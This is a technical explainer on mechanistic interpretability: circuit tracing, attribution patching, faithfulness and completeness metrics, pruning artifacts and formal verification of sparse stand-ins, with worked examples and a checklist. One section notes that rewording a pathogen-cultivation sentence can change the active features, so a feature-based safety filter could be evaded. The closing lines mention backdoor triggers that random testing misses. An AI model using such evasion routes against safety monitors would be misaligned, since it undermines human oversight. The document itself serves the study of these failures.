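Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the second term by the size of the first to get a warning score. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. For the bracket example the score is 4.9, and the correction raises the estimate from 7 to 39 points. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one gives about 99 points. On Llama-3.1-8B, a five-step correction reduced the error by up to 82%. They found that the errors come mainly from later parts of the network, so inspecting only the node isn't enough to tell whether the estimate for it is reliable.

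Attribution patching can also overstate effects. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that the method's scores were about twice as large as the true effects and explained only 27% of their variation. Nanda recommends using it to narrow down the candidates, then checking those with real patching. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) points out that even accurate scores for single nodes don't guarantee that the chosen nodes together form a faithful circuit.

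### Why a model's verdict depends on the answer format

Many developers use language models to grade other models' answers. The grades can change with the answer format, for example when the model has to answer yes or no instead of giving a rating from 1 to 5. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used circuits to look for the cause. In one of their examples, Gemma-3-12B gave two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake a similarity rating of 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. (This is a mild inconsistency, since 3 is the middle of the scale.)

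The study tested Gemma-3 with 12 and 27 billion weights, Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion, and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. The models rated how grammatical a sentence was, whether one statement followed from another, how similar two sentences were, how helpful a response was, and how positive a review was. In another version of each task, they gave a label such as "Yes" or "No" instead of a rating.

For each task, Feldhus and colleagues collected 100 to 500 pairs of prompts with the same wording and length but content that deserved opposite ratings. They scored the edges with a form of attribution patching that also follows information from one token to another. Although the nodes are coarse (each is an attention head or a whole layer of neurons), Gemma-3-12B had about 1.46 million candidate edges on the grammar task.

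To test a circuit, they started with the altered run and restored its highest-scoring edges to their values in the original run:

share recovered = (rating with edges restored − altered rating) / (original rating − altered rating)

Here a rating is the average of the numbers 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gives each. If the original rating is 4.5, the altered rating is 1.5 and the restored rating is 4.2, the circuit recovers 2.7 of the 3 points lost, or 90%.

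In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the difference. Gemma-3-27B needed only five edges for helpfulness. Randomly chosen edges recovered almost nothing. Among the four exceptions, recovery stayed near zero for Gemma-3-12B on helpfulness and reviews. For Llama-3.1-8B, it peaked at about 40% on reviews and rose more slowly on judging whether one statement follows from another. These tests show which edges separate good content from bad within the rating format, but explaining the inconsistency requires comparing formats.

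Feldhus and colleagues therefore traced a second circuit for the label version of each task. Gemma-3-12B's two grammar circuits contained 17 attention heads in total. Three were in both circuits, nine only in the rating circuit and five only in the label circuit. The researchers propose that the shared part forms a stable judgment and that the format-specific parts unreliably turn that judgment into an answer.

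To test this, they recorded the shared part's activations on a prompt that the model rated above 4, and copied them into a label prompt that it would not normally answer positively. If the shared part carries the judgment, the answer should become "Yes" or its equivalent. The table shows how often it did:

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
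| Grammar | 100.0%* | 91.7%* | 25.0%* | 14.9% | 0.0% |
| Does it follow? | 99.1% | 4.0% | 4.2% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Similarity | 100.0% | 5.1% | – | 50.0% | 96.8% |
| Reviews | 66.4% | 31.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Helpfulness | 100.0% | 41.2% | 22.2%* | 7.7%* | 5.3%* |

*26 pairs or fewer.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B fit the explanation well, but in 16 of the 24 combinations fewer than half of the answers changed. Feldhus and colleagues mostly attribute this to the format-specific parts. When a task has three possible labels, for instance, the transferred signal may not favor any one of them enough. But they acknowledge that the shared part's activations may themselves depend on the format.

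Another of their experiments makes that possibility more likely. They measured how the shared part's activations differ between good and bad content, then added twice that difference to the activations in new runs. A difference measured on grammar ratings raised Qwen2.5-7B's average rating for whether statements follow from 2.75 to 4.94, so the signal carries over between tasks. But when they measured the difference on yes-or-no questions about similarity and added it to rating prompts for the same task, the model's average rating fell from 2.86 to 2.08. In the other four models, the same test changed the average by between −0.66 and +0.43.

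Feldhus and colleagues take this failure as support for their account. But if the shared part sent the same signal in both formats, the rating-specific part should have been able to use the added signal as usual. The two formats may share components but represent the judgment differently, in which case some of the inconsistency would arise earlier than Feldhus and colleagues suggest.

None of these interventions fixed the inconsistency. Copying the activations produced a "Yes" for content that deserved a "No", and the successful steering pushed nearly every rating toward 5, whatever the content deserved.

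Feldhus and colleagues also tried reading the judgment directly from one attention head, so that the answer format would matter less. Across three tasks, this reading agreed with human ratings better than the model's stated rating did in 8 of 15 combinations. But the probability-weighted average rating, which requires no knowledge of the circuit, beat the internal reading in 13 of 15.

The circuits were fairly stable when the researchers reworded the instruction. With 200 edges per circuit, the overlap (edges found in both circuits as a share of those found in either) was 67% to 75% for Qwen2.5-7B and 54% to 55% for Gemma-3-12B. Circuits traced on two halves of the data overlapped about as much. Renaming the fields as well, for example from "Sentence" to "Input", lowered the overlap to 42% to 56%. The lowest overlap was 18%, for Qwen2.5-7B's similarity circuit with only 50 edges, which is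 less than is typical for circuits from two different tasks. Choosing another search method can change the edges even more (see "Checking that the sparse part speaks for the whole network").

The study aimed to explain a failure that other researchers had already measured from models' answers. It narrows down where the inconsistency may arise but doesn't predict which new items a model will judge inconsistently.

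### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

In an earlier case, a circuit did lead to a repair. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. They deliberately used only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the right answer perfectly.

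Neurons in such a model are hard to interpret, so they used sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that learn to describe the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

activations = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each v is a fixed pattern of activations, and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present. The features are sparse, meaning that most values of f are zero for any given text. The error is the part the features don't capture, here 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations. Marks and colleagues kept this error in their circuits as a separate node.

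They removed the classifier's reliance on gender in four steps:

1. Estimate how setting each feature to zero would affect the classifier's confidence in the correct label. They averaged the slope over ten points, because a single slope was inaccurate in the early layers.
2. Keep the features with the largest effects. This left 67.
3. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the profession. The researchers rejected 55, including some that promote words associated with women.
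4. Set those 55 features to zero and, if necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biased data.

The test set for the resulting classifier had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% would mean it no longer relies on gender.

| Version | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
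|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed instead | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, the repaired classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data. The researchers also tried removing neurons, but they couldn't interpret the neurons well enough to choose by eye, so they used the balanced data to choose them. Even with that help, removing neurons worked less well.

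This failure was also known in advance, because Marks and colleagues had planted it. But the procedure doesn't need gender labels or a list of suspected cues, so a person reading the 67 features could in principle notice an unexpected cue. The experiment doesn't show how often that would happen, because the people judging the features knew that gender was the problem.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on larger models:

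| Version | Gemma-2-2B: profession | Worst group | Gemma-2-9B: profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.6% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| Gender features removed | 72.8% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 94.2% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| Linear probe on a few features | 90.5% | 87.5% | 95.0% | 91.0% |

Without retraining, removing the features raised profession accuracy by only 3 and 6 points, compared with 27 points in Pythia-70M. Gender accuracy still fell to about 52%, so the removal worked, but the remaining classifier was poor at recognizing professions until it was retrained. The linear probe, which fits a simple classifier to a few features without tracing a circuit, came close to the retrained version on the smaller model and matched it on the larger one. The features may therefore be more useful for this repair than the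 circuit connecting them.

Yin and colleagues also propose a faster search that needs no patching or slopes. It predicts each later feature from earlier ones, using the same absolute-value penalty as the elastic net to set most of the links to zero. The search took 107 seconds when used to repair the Gemma-2-9B classifier, compared with 908 for the older method, and gave similar accuracy after retraining. But it links features that vary together, and these may not affect each other. In GPT-2 Small, it linked a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self", which Yin and colleagues call a spurious correlation. Before using such a link to explain an error, a researcher would have to test it by intervening in the model.

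### Smaller circuits from ordinary neurons

A sparse autoencoder takes extra training and leaves part of the model's activations unexplained. Marks and colleagues accepted these drawbacks because neurons seemed to be much worse units of analysis. On a grammar task, fewer than 100 nodes from their autoencoders explained most of Pythia-70M's performance, but explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons.

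*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that much of this difference came from where researchers had measured the neurons. Each layer of neurons multiplies its activations by another matrix before adding the result to the model's channels. Earlier work had treated the outputs of that matrix as neurons, although each output mixes the activations of many actual neurons. Using the activations before the matrix made the circuits in Llama-3.1-8B about 100 times smaller.

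Scoring neurons with a different method, RelP, made the circuits smaller still. When RelP computes gradients, it treats some parts of the calculation, such as the attention weights, as constant, which makes the rest closer to linear. It needs one backward pass per example, whereas the researchers' version of the older method needed ten. The researchers used the simplified gradients only to choose neurons, and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

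The task was to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete" and not with "managers". Arora and colleagues chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 new pairs. They measured

faithfulness = (lead with only the circuit − lead with no neurons) / (lead in the full model − lead with no neurons)

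where the lead is the score of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one, and "no neurons" means that every neuron stays at its average. About 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness. Freezing those 200 and leaving the others active removed nearly all of the model's ability to choose the right form. The count treats the same neuron at two different words as two nodes, and the test leaves attention running in full, so the 200 neurons are not a complete account of how the model solves the task.

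These circuits were about as small as those made from autoencoder features, which revises the earlier conclusion about neurons. But neurons in a small circuit can still be polysemantic and hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues also traced how the model gets from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, and they could change its output by adjusting small groups of neurons. The circuits for both tasks show how the model carries out a known ability, but neither explained an error or revealed a new one.

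### Smaller circuits from sparse factors

Yan and colleagues instead get small circuits by changing the units that circuits are made of. They rewrite a weight matrix as two sparse ones, rank the intermediate units by attribution patching, and keep the top few. They then use mean ablation to test whether the circuit is sufficient and necessary.

They measure a circuit's size mainly by its active edges, the nonzero weights leading into and out of its selected units. When they replaced one matrix in GPT-2 Small, their circuits needed far fewer active edges on all four tasks to perform as well as circuits from two methods that train replacement units. The same was true for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-27B. Their method also needed less than 1% as much text as the two trained methods.

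To check where the advantage came from, they split the GPT-2 matrix into two dense matrices that reproduced it exactly. Circuits built from the resulting units needed more active edges than circuits from the sparse version. So the sparse weights help keep circuits small, and dividing a matrix into new units isn't enough by itself.

A small number of edges can still involve many units. In one GPT-2 Small experiment, the rewritten matrices had 9,208 units. Yan and colleagues examined six of the 512 units ranked highest for a task in which the model has to continue with a larger number. They labelled them using other text. Four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, while the other two responded to grammar and names. This suggests that the ranking found relevant units, but these six labels don't show what the other 506 do or when the model would choose a number that is too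 small.

They also used one unit to edit the original dense model. For the prompt "The opposite of up is", the edit raised the score of "down" relative to "left" by 0.216, with very little effect on seven unrelated prompts. An edit based directly on the model's activation for that prompt better balanced the intended change against side effects. The experiment shows how a unit could help correct an answer already known to be wrong. As in the neuron study, the tasks were standard tests of abilities, and the circuits did not explain a known failure or uncover a new one.

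## Checking that the sparse part speaks for the whole network

People who trace a circuit usually report how well it does its task with the rest of the network switched off. A circuit can do very well on that test and still predict errors that the full network doesn't make, or miss errors that the full network does make.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Besides the faithfulness score for their neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues use one called completeness, which measures how well the network does the task without the circuit. In a general form, the two are

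faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full network) − m(nothing))

completeness = (m(everything else) − m(nothing)) / (m(full network) − m(nothing))

where m measures performance, for example by the lead of the right answer over the wrong one. The words in brackets name the parts that stay active while the researcher ablates all the others. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it helps with the task.

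The invented wolf-and-dog network can serve as an example. Its pruned version keeps only the weights for a snout and for snow. Let m be the distance by which the score falls on the correct side of the threshold of 1.5, with zero ablation of the other features:

| Active features | Wolf on snow | Dog on grass, 40 cues | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Snout and snow | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
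| Dog cues | −1.5 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| None | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Faithfulness is 1.9/2.5 = 0.76 and completeness is 0.6/2.5 = 0.24. The circuit classifies both photos correctly, but the completeness score indicates that something outside it also contributes. The circuit omits the dog cues, and without them it gives a false alarm about an ordinary dog on snow.

Suppose the dog in the test photo shows only five cues. Faithfulness rises to 0.96 and completeness falls to 0.04, scores most people would accept. But the network and the circuit are the same as before, and the false alarm about a dog with 40 cues remains. The scores apply only to the inputs used to calculate them, and someone looking for failures is mostly interested in other inputs.

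### Scores that change with the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-tested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small. The circuit picks the right name to complete sentences like the one about John, Mary and the bag. The researchers who found it had reported that it recovers 87% of the full model's lead for the right name over the other name.

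Miller and colleagues varied the test by ablating whole nodes or single edges, replacing activations with averages or with activations from another prompt, and doing this at every word or only at the positions that the circuit left out. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The combination that best matched the original description of the circuit had a median score well above 100%, so the circuit usually favored the right name more strongly than the full model did.

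The score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's leads on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the average leads gives 2.0/2.25 = 89%, while averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. In the real circuit, a few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent, and the average concealed large errors in both directions. For this reason, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) recommends examining the inputs on which the circuit and the full model differ most.

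We can't always say which ablation is correct. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer that was compiled from a known program instead of trained. At each point in a text, it outputs the share of characters so far that are an "x". One edge carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every text. The edge counts as part of the circuit if we test it by setting its signal to zero, because that destroys the positions, but not if we test it by swapping in the signal from another text, because that changes nothing.

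The same applies to the circuit for names. Zero ablation can reveal how the model decides that a name should come next, while mean ablation, like swapping activations between two prompts, keeps that decision fixed.

Faithfulness scores sometimes rank circuits in the wrong order. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size from the same search method. They calculated the usual faithfulness score on one set of prompts, then measured on new prompts how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model or, for one of the four tasks, the correct answer. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method, the circuit with the better score did worse on the new prompts.

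These wrong choices were only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points worse on average. That is one or two of the 100 test prompts, so some of the wrong choices may be due to chance. Zero ablation can lead to much worse choices. When the researchers made various changes to a known circuit for comparing years, the worse of two versions scored better in 53.4% of pairs under zero ablation, and those versions were 25.5 points worse on average. With activations from other prompts in place of zeros, this happened in only 4.4% of pairs.

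Geng and colleagues think this happens because ablation gives the circuit inputs it never receives in normal use, so a circuit's score partly depends on how well it happens to handle them. They took 100 wrong rankings and restored some of the full model's signals to both circuits in each. This corrected 96 of the rankings, and in 60 cases restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. Their measure of the "better" circuit has a similar weakness, because they also replaced the rest of the model when they counted matching answers.

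### A replication of the sparse-trained circuits

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, published in February 2026, Drori repeated the main experiments of Gao and colleagues with models trained on simple stories instead of code. The work was part of a fellowship program at Anthropic. Drori pruned the models for three tasks:

- After a phrase such as "when Rita went home," choose "she" or "he".
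- After a phrase such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", choose "him" or "her" to match the first name.
- End a sentence with a period or a question mark.

Most of the original findings held up. On both pronoun tasks, models with sparse weights had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked easy to interpret. Drori then checked whether the circuits worked as the full models did, and found four problems.

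The most striking result came from a nonsense version of the first task, in which Drori made "is" the right next word after a male name and "when" the right one after a female name. The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The nonsense circuit's larger size is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few. Someone who studied that circuit without knowing its origin might wrongly conclude that the model had learned the rule.

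Another problem was that the pruned circuit lacked one of the full model's attention patterns. In the full model, one attention head attends from the end of the phrase to the name. The circuit had no nodes for this head's queries or keys, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the remaining value nodes responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so an average over the whole phrase carried little except the name. The circuit therefore didn't show how the full model finds the name.

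Some nodes changed meaning after pruning. One node was negative for female names in the pruned model and positive for male names in the full model. At the end of the prompt, another node's activation depended on the gender of the first name in the pruned model, but didn't depend on the first name in the full model. A third node distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned model. Khakzar and colleagues had already found that pruning image networks can activate inactive neurons. Here, pruning gave new roles to neurons that were already active.

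The last problem matters most for predicting failures. For the task with two names, Drori pruned on prompts in which one name was male and the other female. A model can get such prompts right either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names have the same gender, the second rule is always wrong. The full model was right on 89% of the prompts with opposite genders and 81% of those with the same gender, so it must mostly have used a rule that works on both kinds of prompt.

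Drori ran the pruning 100 times, changing only the random starting mask and the order of the examples. In 77 runs, the circuit reached the target loss of 0.15, but many of these circuits got almost every same-gender prompt wrong. Anyone who studied one of them would have predicted a serious weakness that the full model doesn't have, and another run with the same settings could have led to the opposite prediction.

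Drori used zero ablation because it usually gave much smaller circuits than the mean ablation that Gao and colleagues had used. In hindsight, Drori thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have needed about 100 nodes for choosing between "he" and "she". Because the ablation methods differ, the results do not directly test the circuits that Gao and colleagues published, and the bracket circuit did pass a harder test when the full model made the errors predicted from the circuit. Drori also stresses that the experiments show a flaw in the pruning method and say little about whether training with sparse weights is a good idea.

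### Masks can create a skill

Earlier work on untrained networks makes Drori's nonsense circuit less surprising. A digit classifier with random weights is right about 10% of the time, the same as guessing. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) found masks, which it named "supermasks", that raise accuracy far above chance without changing any of the remaining weights.

*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) introduced a better way to search for subnetworks. The method gives every weight a score, keeps the highest-scoring weights in each layer, and trains only the scores. In a large image network with random weights, it found a subnetwork that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet. The weights stayed at their random values, so the subnetwork's accuracy came entirely from the choice of which weights to keep.

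Their explanation is that a large network has an enormous number of possible parts. If each part has a tiny chance q of being good enough by luck, and there are S parts, then

chance that no part is good enough = (1 − q)^S

This is only a rough guide, because it treats the parts as independent, which they aren't. Still, a network with just 40 weights has 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible masks. If one in a billion works, there are about 1,000 working masks.

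The same reasoning applies to circuits. In a model with 10,000 nodes, there are more than 10³³ ways to choose 10 nodes and more than 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30. Most of these choices do nothing useful, but a larger circuit gives the search far more of them to try. The nonsense task therefore provides a useful baseline for circuit size. If a circuit for a real task is nearly as large as one for a meaningless task, much of its apparent skill may come from the search rather than the original model.

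Researchers often compare a circuit with random circuits of the same size instead. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which traces how models represent whether something is alive, found that its circuits were 86 to 94 percentage points more faithful than random ones. This rules out the possibility that any set of that many edges would do, but not the problem that Drori found, because nobody had optimized the random circuits for the task.

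### Normalization makes small circuits look stronger

Transformers contain normalization layers, which keep activations within a steady range. In a common version, the layer divides each channel by the typical size of all the channels for that token:

normalized value = value / √(average of all the squared values)

Suppose ten nodes each add 1 to the signal for the right answer, and the typical size of the activations is 50. The normalized signal is 10/50 = 0.2. A pruned circuit that keeps only two of the ten nodes has a signal of 2, but pruning also removes most of the other activity, so the typical size falls to 5. The normalized signal is now 2/5 = 0.4, twice as strong as in the full network, although the circuit has only a fifth of the evidence.

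Drori found that the activations entering the last normalization layer were smaller in the pruned models, so the layer scaled them up more. Removing a single attention head can have a similar effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) removed individual heads and froze all later parts of the model except the divisor in the normalization layers. The model still recovered a significant part of the right answer's lead.

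One remedy is to run the full model first, save its divisors and use them in the pruned model. In the example, this reduces the signal to 2/50 = 0.04, and the circuit no longer looks convincing. Zhang's study of pruned vision transformers limited the rescaling for the same reason. When Drori froze the divisors, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss, which suggests that the smaller ones had relied on the rescaling.

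Freezing did not reliably make the circuits faithful. With 3,072 channels, the circuits handled same-gender prompts better than before, but with 1,024 channels they did worse. Drori found this surprising. The results may be mixed because the search settings were tuned once for each model and then used for all 100 runs, so a lucky or unlucky choice would have affected every run.

Freezing the rescaling had a clearer benefit in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which looks for backup parts of GPT-2 Small that take over when the main ones are missing. The chance that the method ranked a known backup above another part rose from 94.1% to 98.3%. The rescaling had therefore made the backups harder to identify, but it hadn't caused the result.

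### Removing parts in random combinations

Another remedy, suggested in the discussion of Drori's results, is to change which parts the test removes. Normally the test removes everything outside the circuit at once, so a pruner can delete two important parts whose effects cancel. Suppose one part adds 3 to the score of the right answer and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so they seem irrelevant, but removing only one changes the score by 3.

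A stricter test removes random combinations of the supposedly irrelevant parts, or searches for the most damaging combination, as Bushnaq and colleagues did. Testing circuits this way may also make it unnecessary to freeze the normalization layers.

If the search can use a different combination for every prompt, it may add up small random effects until even a good circuit fails. One way to prevent this is to require a single combination for a whole batch of prompts.

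Drori also checked directly how many of the full model's 20 most important nodes were in the circuit. Every circuit did badly. But the missing nodes' activations were hard to interpret, and Drori suspects that these nodes mostly keep the model's activations in their usual range. If so, a circuit could fail this check and still describe the interesting part of the calculation.

Drori expects attribution graphs, which show which features of a simpler stand-in network contributed to one answer, to be more faithful because they aren't pruned by directly optimizing for the task loss. But *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model that calculates in several steps, and a common type of stand-in that replaced those steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. The stand-in's outputs matched the model's, but it no longer showed the intermediate steps, where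 something might go wrong.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit that passes these tests may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used a network so small that they could try every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, a function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own.

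A circuit can be described as a series of logic steps, such as "A or B" followed by "but not both". On average, about 536 such descriptions fitted the activations of a single circuit, for a total of more than 45,000 across all the circuits. The number grew quickly with network size. It fell when one network had to learn several functions at once, which left fewer spare parts for each, but levelled off after about four functions.

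Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that these are toy networks and that large language models might differ.

Language models have the same problem. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit that does the John-and-Mary task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges. Each circuit got every answer right with all other edges set to zero. One had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96, or 4.1% of the edges in either. Even without the penalty, the circuits from 20 runs with different random starting points had only 20 edges in common.

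Chen and colleagues intersected many circuits and found a small shared core of three edges, which on their own gave the right answer 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three from the full model had almost no effect, but removing any two cut its accuracy from 100% to about 31%. A test that removes one edge at a time would therefore have made all three look unimportant. When the researchers split the task by the order of the names, they could find good circuits for each half without any of the three edges.

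With a different method, circuits overlapped much more when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word than when they only had to do the task. Requiring this match is also more useful for finding failures, because it favors keeping parts that make wrong answers more or less likely.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits with different wiring can perform the same calculation. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models for copying a word from earlier in the text, using either common or rare words. The circuits looked specialized, and those for rare words were larger, but edges found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most kinds of word were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

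They also warn against testing a circuit with every outgoing connection of its nodes kept, as some researchers do, because this includes connections that the search rejected. It raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the chosen connections.

Several circuits can fit the same network, and whether this matters depends on what they predict. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. If ten circuits are wired differently but give the same answers on new kinds of input, someone looking for failures can use any of them. Drori's 77 circuits gave different answers on such inputs. Their disagreement pointed to prompts with two names of the same gender, which could show which rule the full model followed.

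### Simplified models on new kinds of input

Friedman and colleagues found that simplified versions of a bracket-matching model could do either worse or better than the original on unfamiliar patterns. They repeated the experiment with models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained these models on Java, then simplified one attention head at a time by keeping only the strongest directions in its queries and keys. Among the cases the original model got right, they counted how often the simplified model made the same prediction.

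The simplified model agreed with the original more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was widest for words that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. That head seemed to copy earlier words, which depends on matching them exactly. The gap was smaller for spaces and common keywords, whose prediction depends more on nearby text.

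However, more deeply nested Java code produced no clear gap. Distribution shifts differ in their effects, so passing one test on new inputs doesn't guarantee passing another.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that the gaps may arise because they used 1,000 training sequences to choose which directions to keep, which favors features that vary a lot in familiar text. A feature that varies little in that text can still be essential on other inputs. Circuits may have a similar problem, because pruning can remove any node that doesn't matter on the sample inputs. Adding examples of the expected shift to the sample may help, but only with shifts that someone has anticipated.

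### Mathematical guarantees

Tests can cover only some of the possible inputs, so some researchers try to prove that a simplified network stays close to the original on a whole range of them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this while searching for a circuit. Their program starts with the full network and removes a part only if it can show that a chosen condition for faithfulness still holds. When it stops, removing any single remaining part would break the condition. The guarantee covers only that condition, and other circuits, including smaller ones, may also meet it.

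In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study sparse stand-ins for parts of language models, such as the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues used to find gender features. They first show that a small change of wording can easily change the interpretation. In their example, a sentence about cultivating a pathogen activates features for pathogens, but when it is slightly reworded, the main features concern workplace culture. A filter based on these features would block the first sentence and allow the second.

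To measure the risk, they construct a region that contains many rewordings of a sentence, as they appear inside the model. They then look for a number δ such that

|output of the original part − output of the stand-in| ≤ δ in every channel, for every point in the region

δ must be at least as large as the error at any bad point found. A verification program can prove that the error never exceeds some larger value, so the true worst-case error lies between the two. For GPT-2, both values tended to rise in later layers, so the stand-ins do become less accurate there.

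Ladner and Althoff then retrained one of the stand-ins to keep its worst-case error small, which lowered the proven limit on that error by about 90%. But of the 20 most active features, only two or three were certain to stay among the top 20 under rewording. A faithful stand-in would show some of this instability, because GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases when the researchers replaced a single word with a synonym.

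These proofs cover one layer at a time, and the method can't yet handle a whole language model. Ladner and Althoff also point out that a faithful stand-in can be incomplete. If it has too few features, it may have none for some unsafe behaviour, and nobody reading the features would notice. Their proofs concern trained stand-ins rather than pruned circuits, but a pruned circuit can be incomplete in the same way.

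### A checklist for predicted failures

Anyone who wants to use a circuit to predict failures can apply these checks in order:

1. **Prune for a nonsense task.** Keep the same inputs but assign meaningless answers, and search with the same settings and target loss. If the nonsense circuit is about as small as the real one, don't interpret either.
2. **Repeat the search with several random seeds.** Note which parts most runs share, and run all the circuits on new inputs to see where their predictions differ. Ten circuits that agree are better evidence than one, though they can all share the same error.
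3. **Use more than one kind of ablation.** Compare zero ablation, mean ablation and activations from other prompts, and try removing random combinations of parts. Freeze the normalization layers in at least one version. Report the worst inputs as well as the average, and measure completeness as well as faithfulness.
4. **Compare the circuit with the full network on shifted inputs.** Include cases in which two plausible rules give different answers, such as prompts with two names of the same gender. The target should be the full network's own answers, including its mistakes.
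5. **Try the predicted failure on the unpruned network.** Write down the prediction first, and also test similar inputs on which the circuit predicts no failure. If the network fails 30% of the time on both, the circuit hasn't predicted anything.

The fifth check can succeed even if the circuit did badly on the others. Inputs on which a network fails are enough to show that it has a weakness, however they were found. The two-weight version of the wolf-and-dog network gave a false alarm about ordinary dogs on snow, but it still led to a real failure, the dog in the drift.

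Even when the network fails as predicted, it may fail for a different reason than the circuit suggests, in which case a repair based on the circuit may not work. More specific predictions help to distinguish the causes. If snow causes the error, replacing it with grass and leaving the dog unchanged should correct the answer. If the loss of dog cues also matters, the error should appear only when fewer than ten of the cues are visible, because 1.8 − 9 × 0.03 is above 1.5 and 1.8 − 10 × 0.03 is not.

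A claim that the network has no weakness of some kind is much harder to support, because it covers every input of that kind. A part that the circuit leaves out, or includes with the wrong role, could cause a failure on an untested input. In the invented network, for example, freezing the dog cues at their average hid the one real error. To support the claim, an account of the network must be faithful on all the relevant inputs and complete enough that nothing outside it can change the answer.

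Testing alone can't rule out rare failures. If a network fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that it passes all of n random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. A network that fails on one in 1,000 inputs therefore has about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 of 3,000 random tests. This calculation assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the tests, which isn't true of photos that contain a backdoor's trigger.
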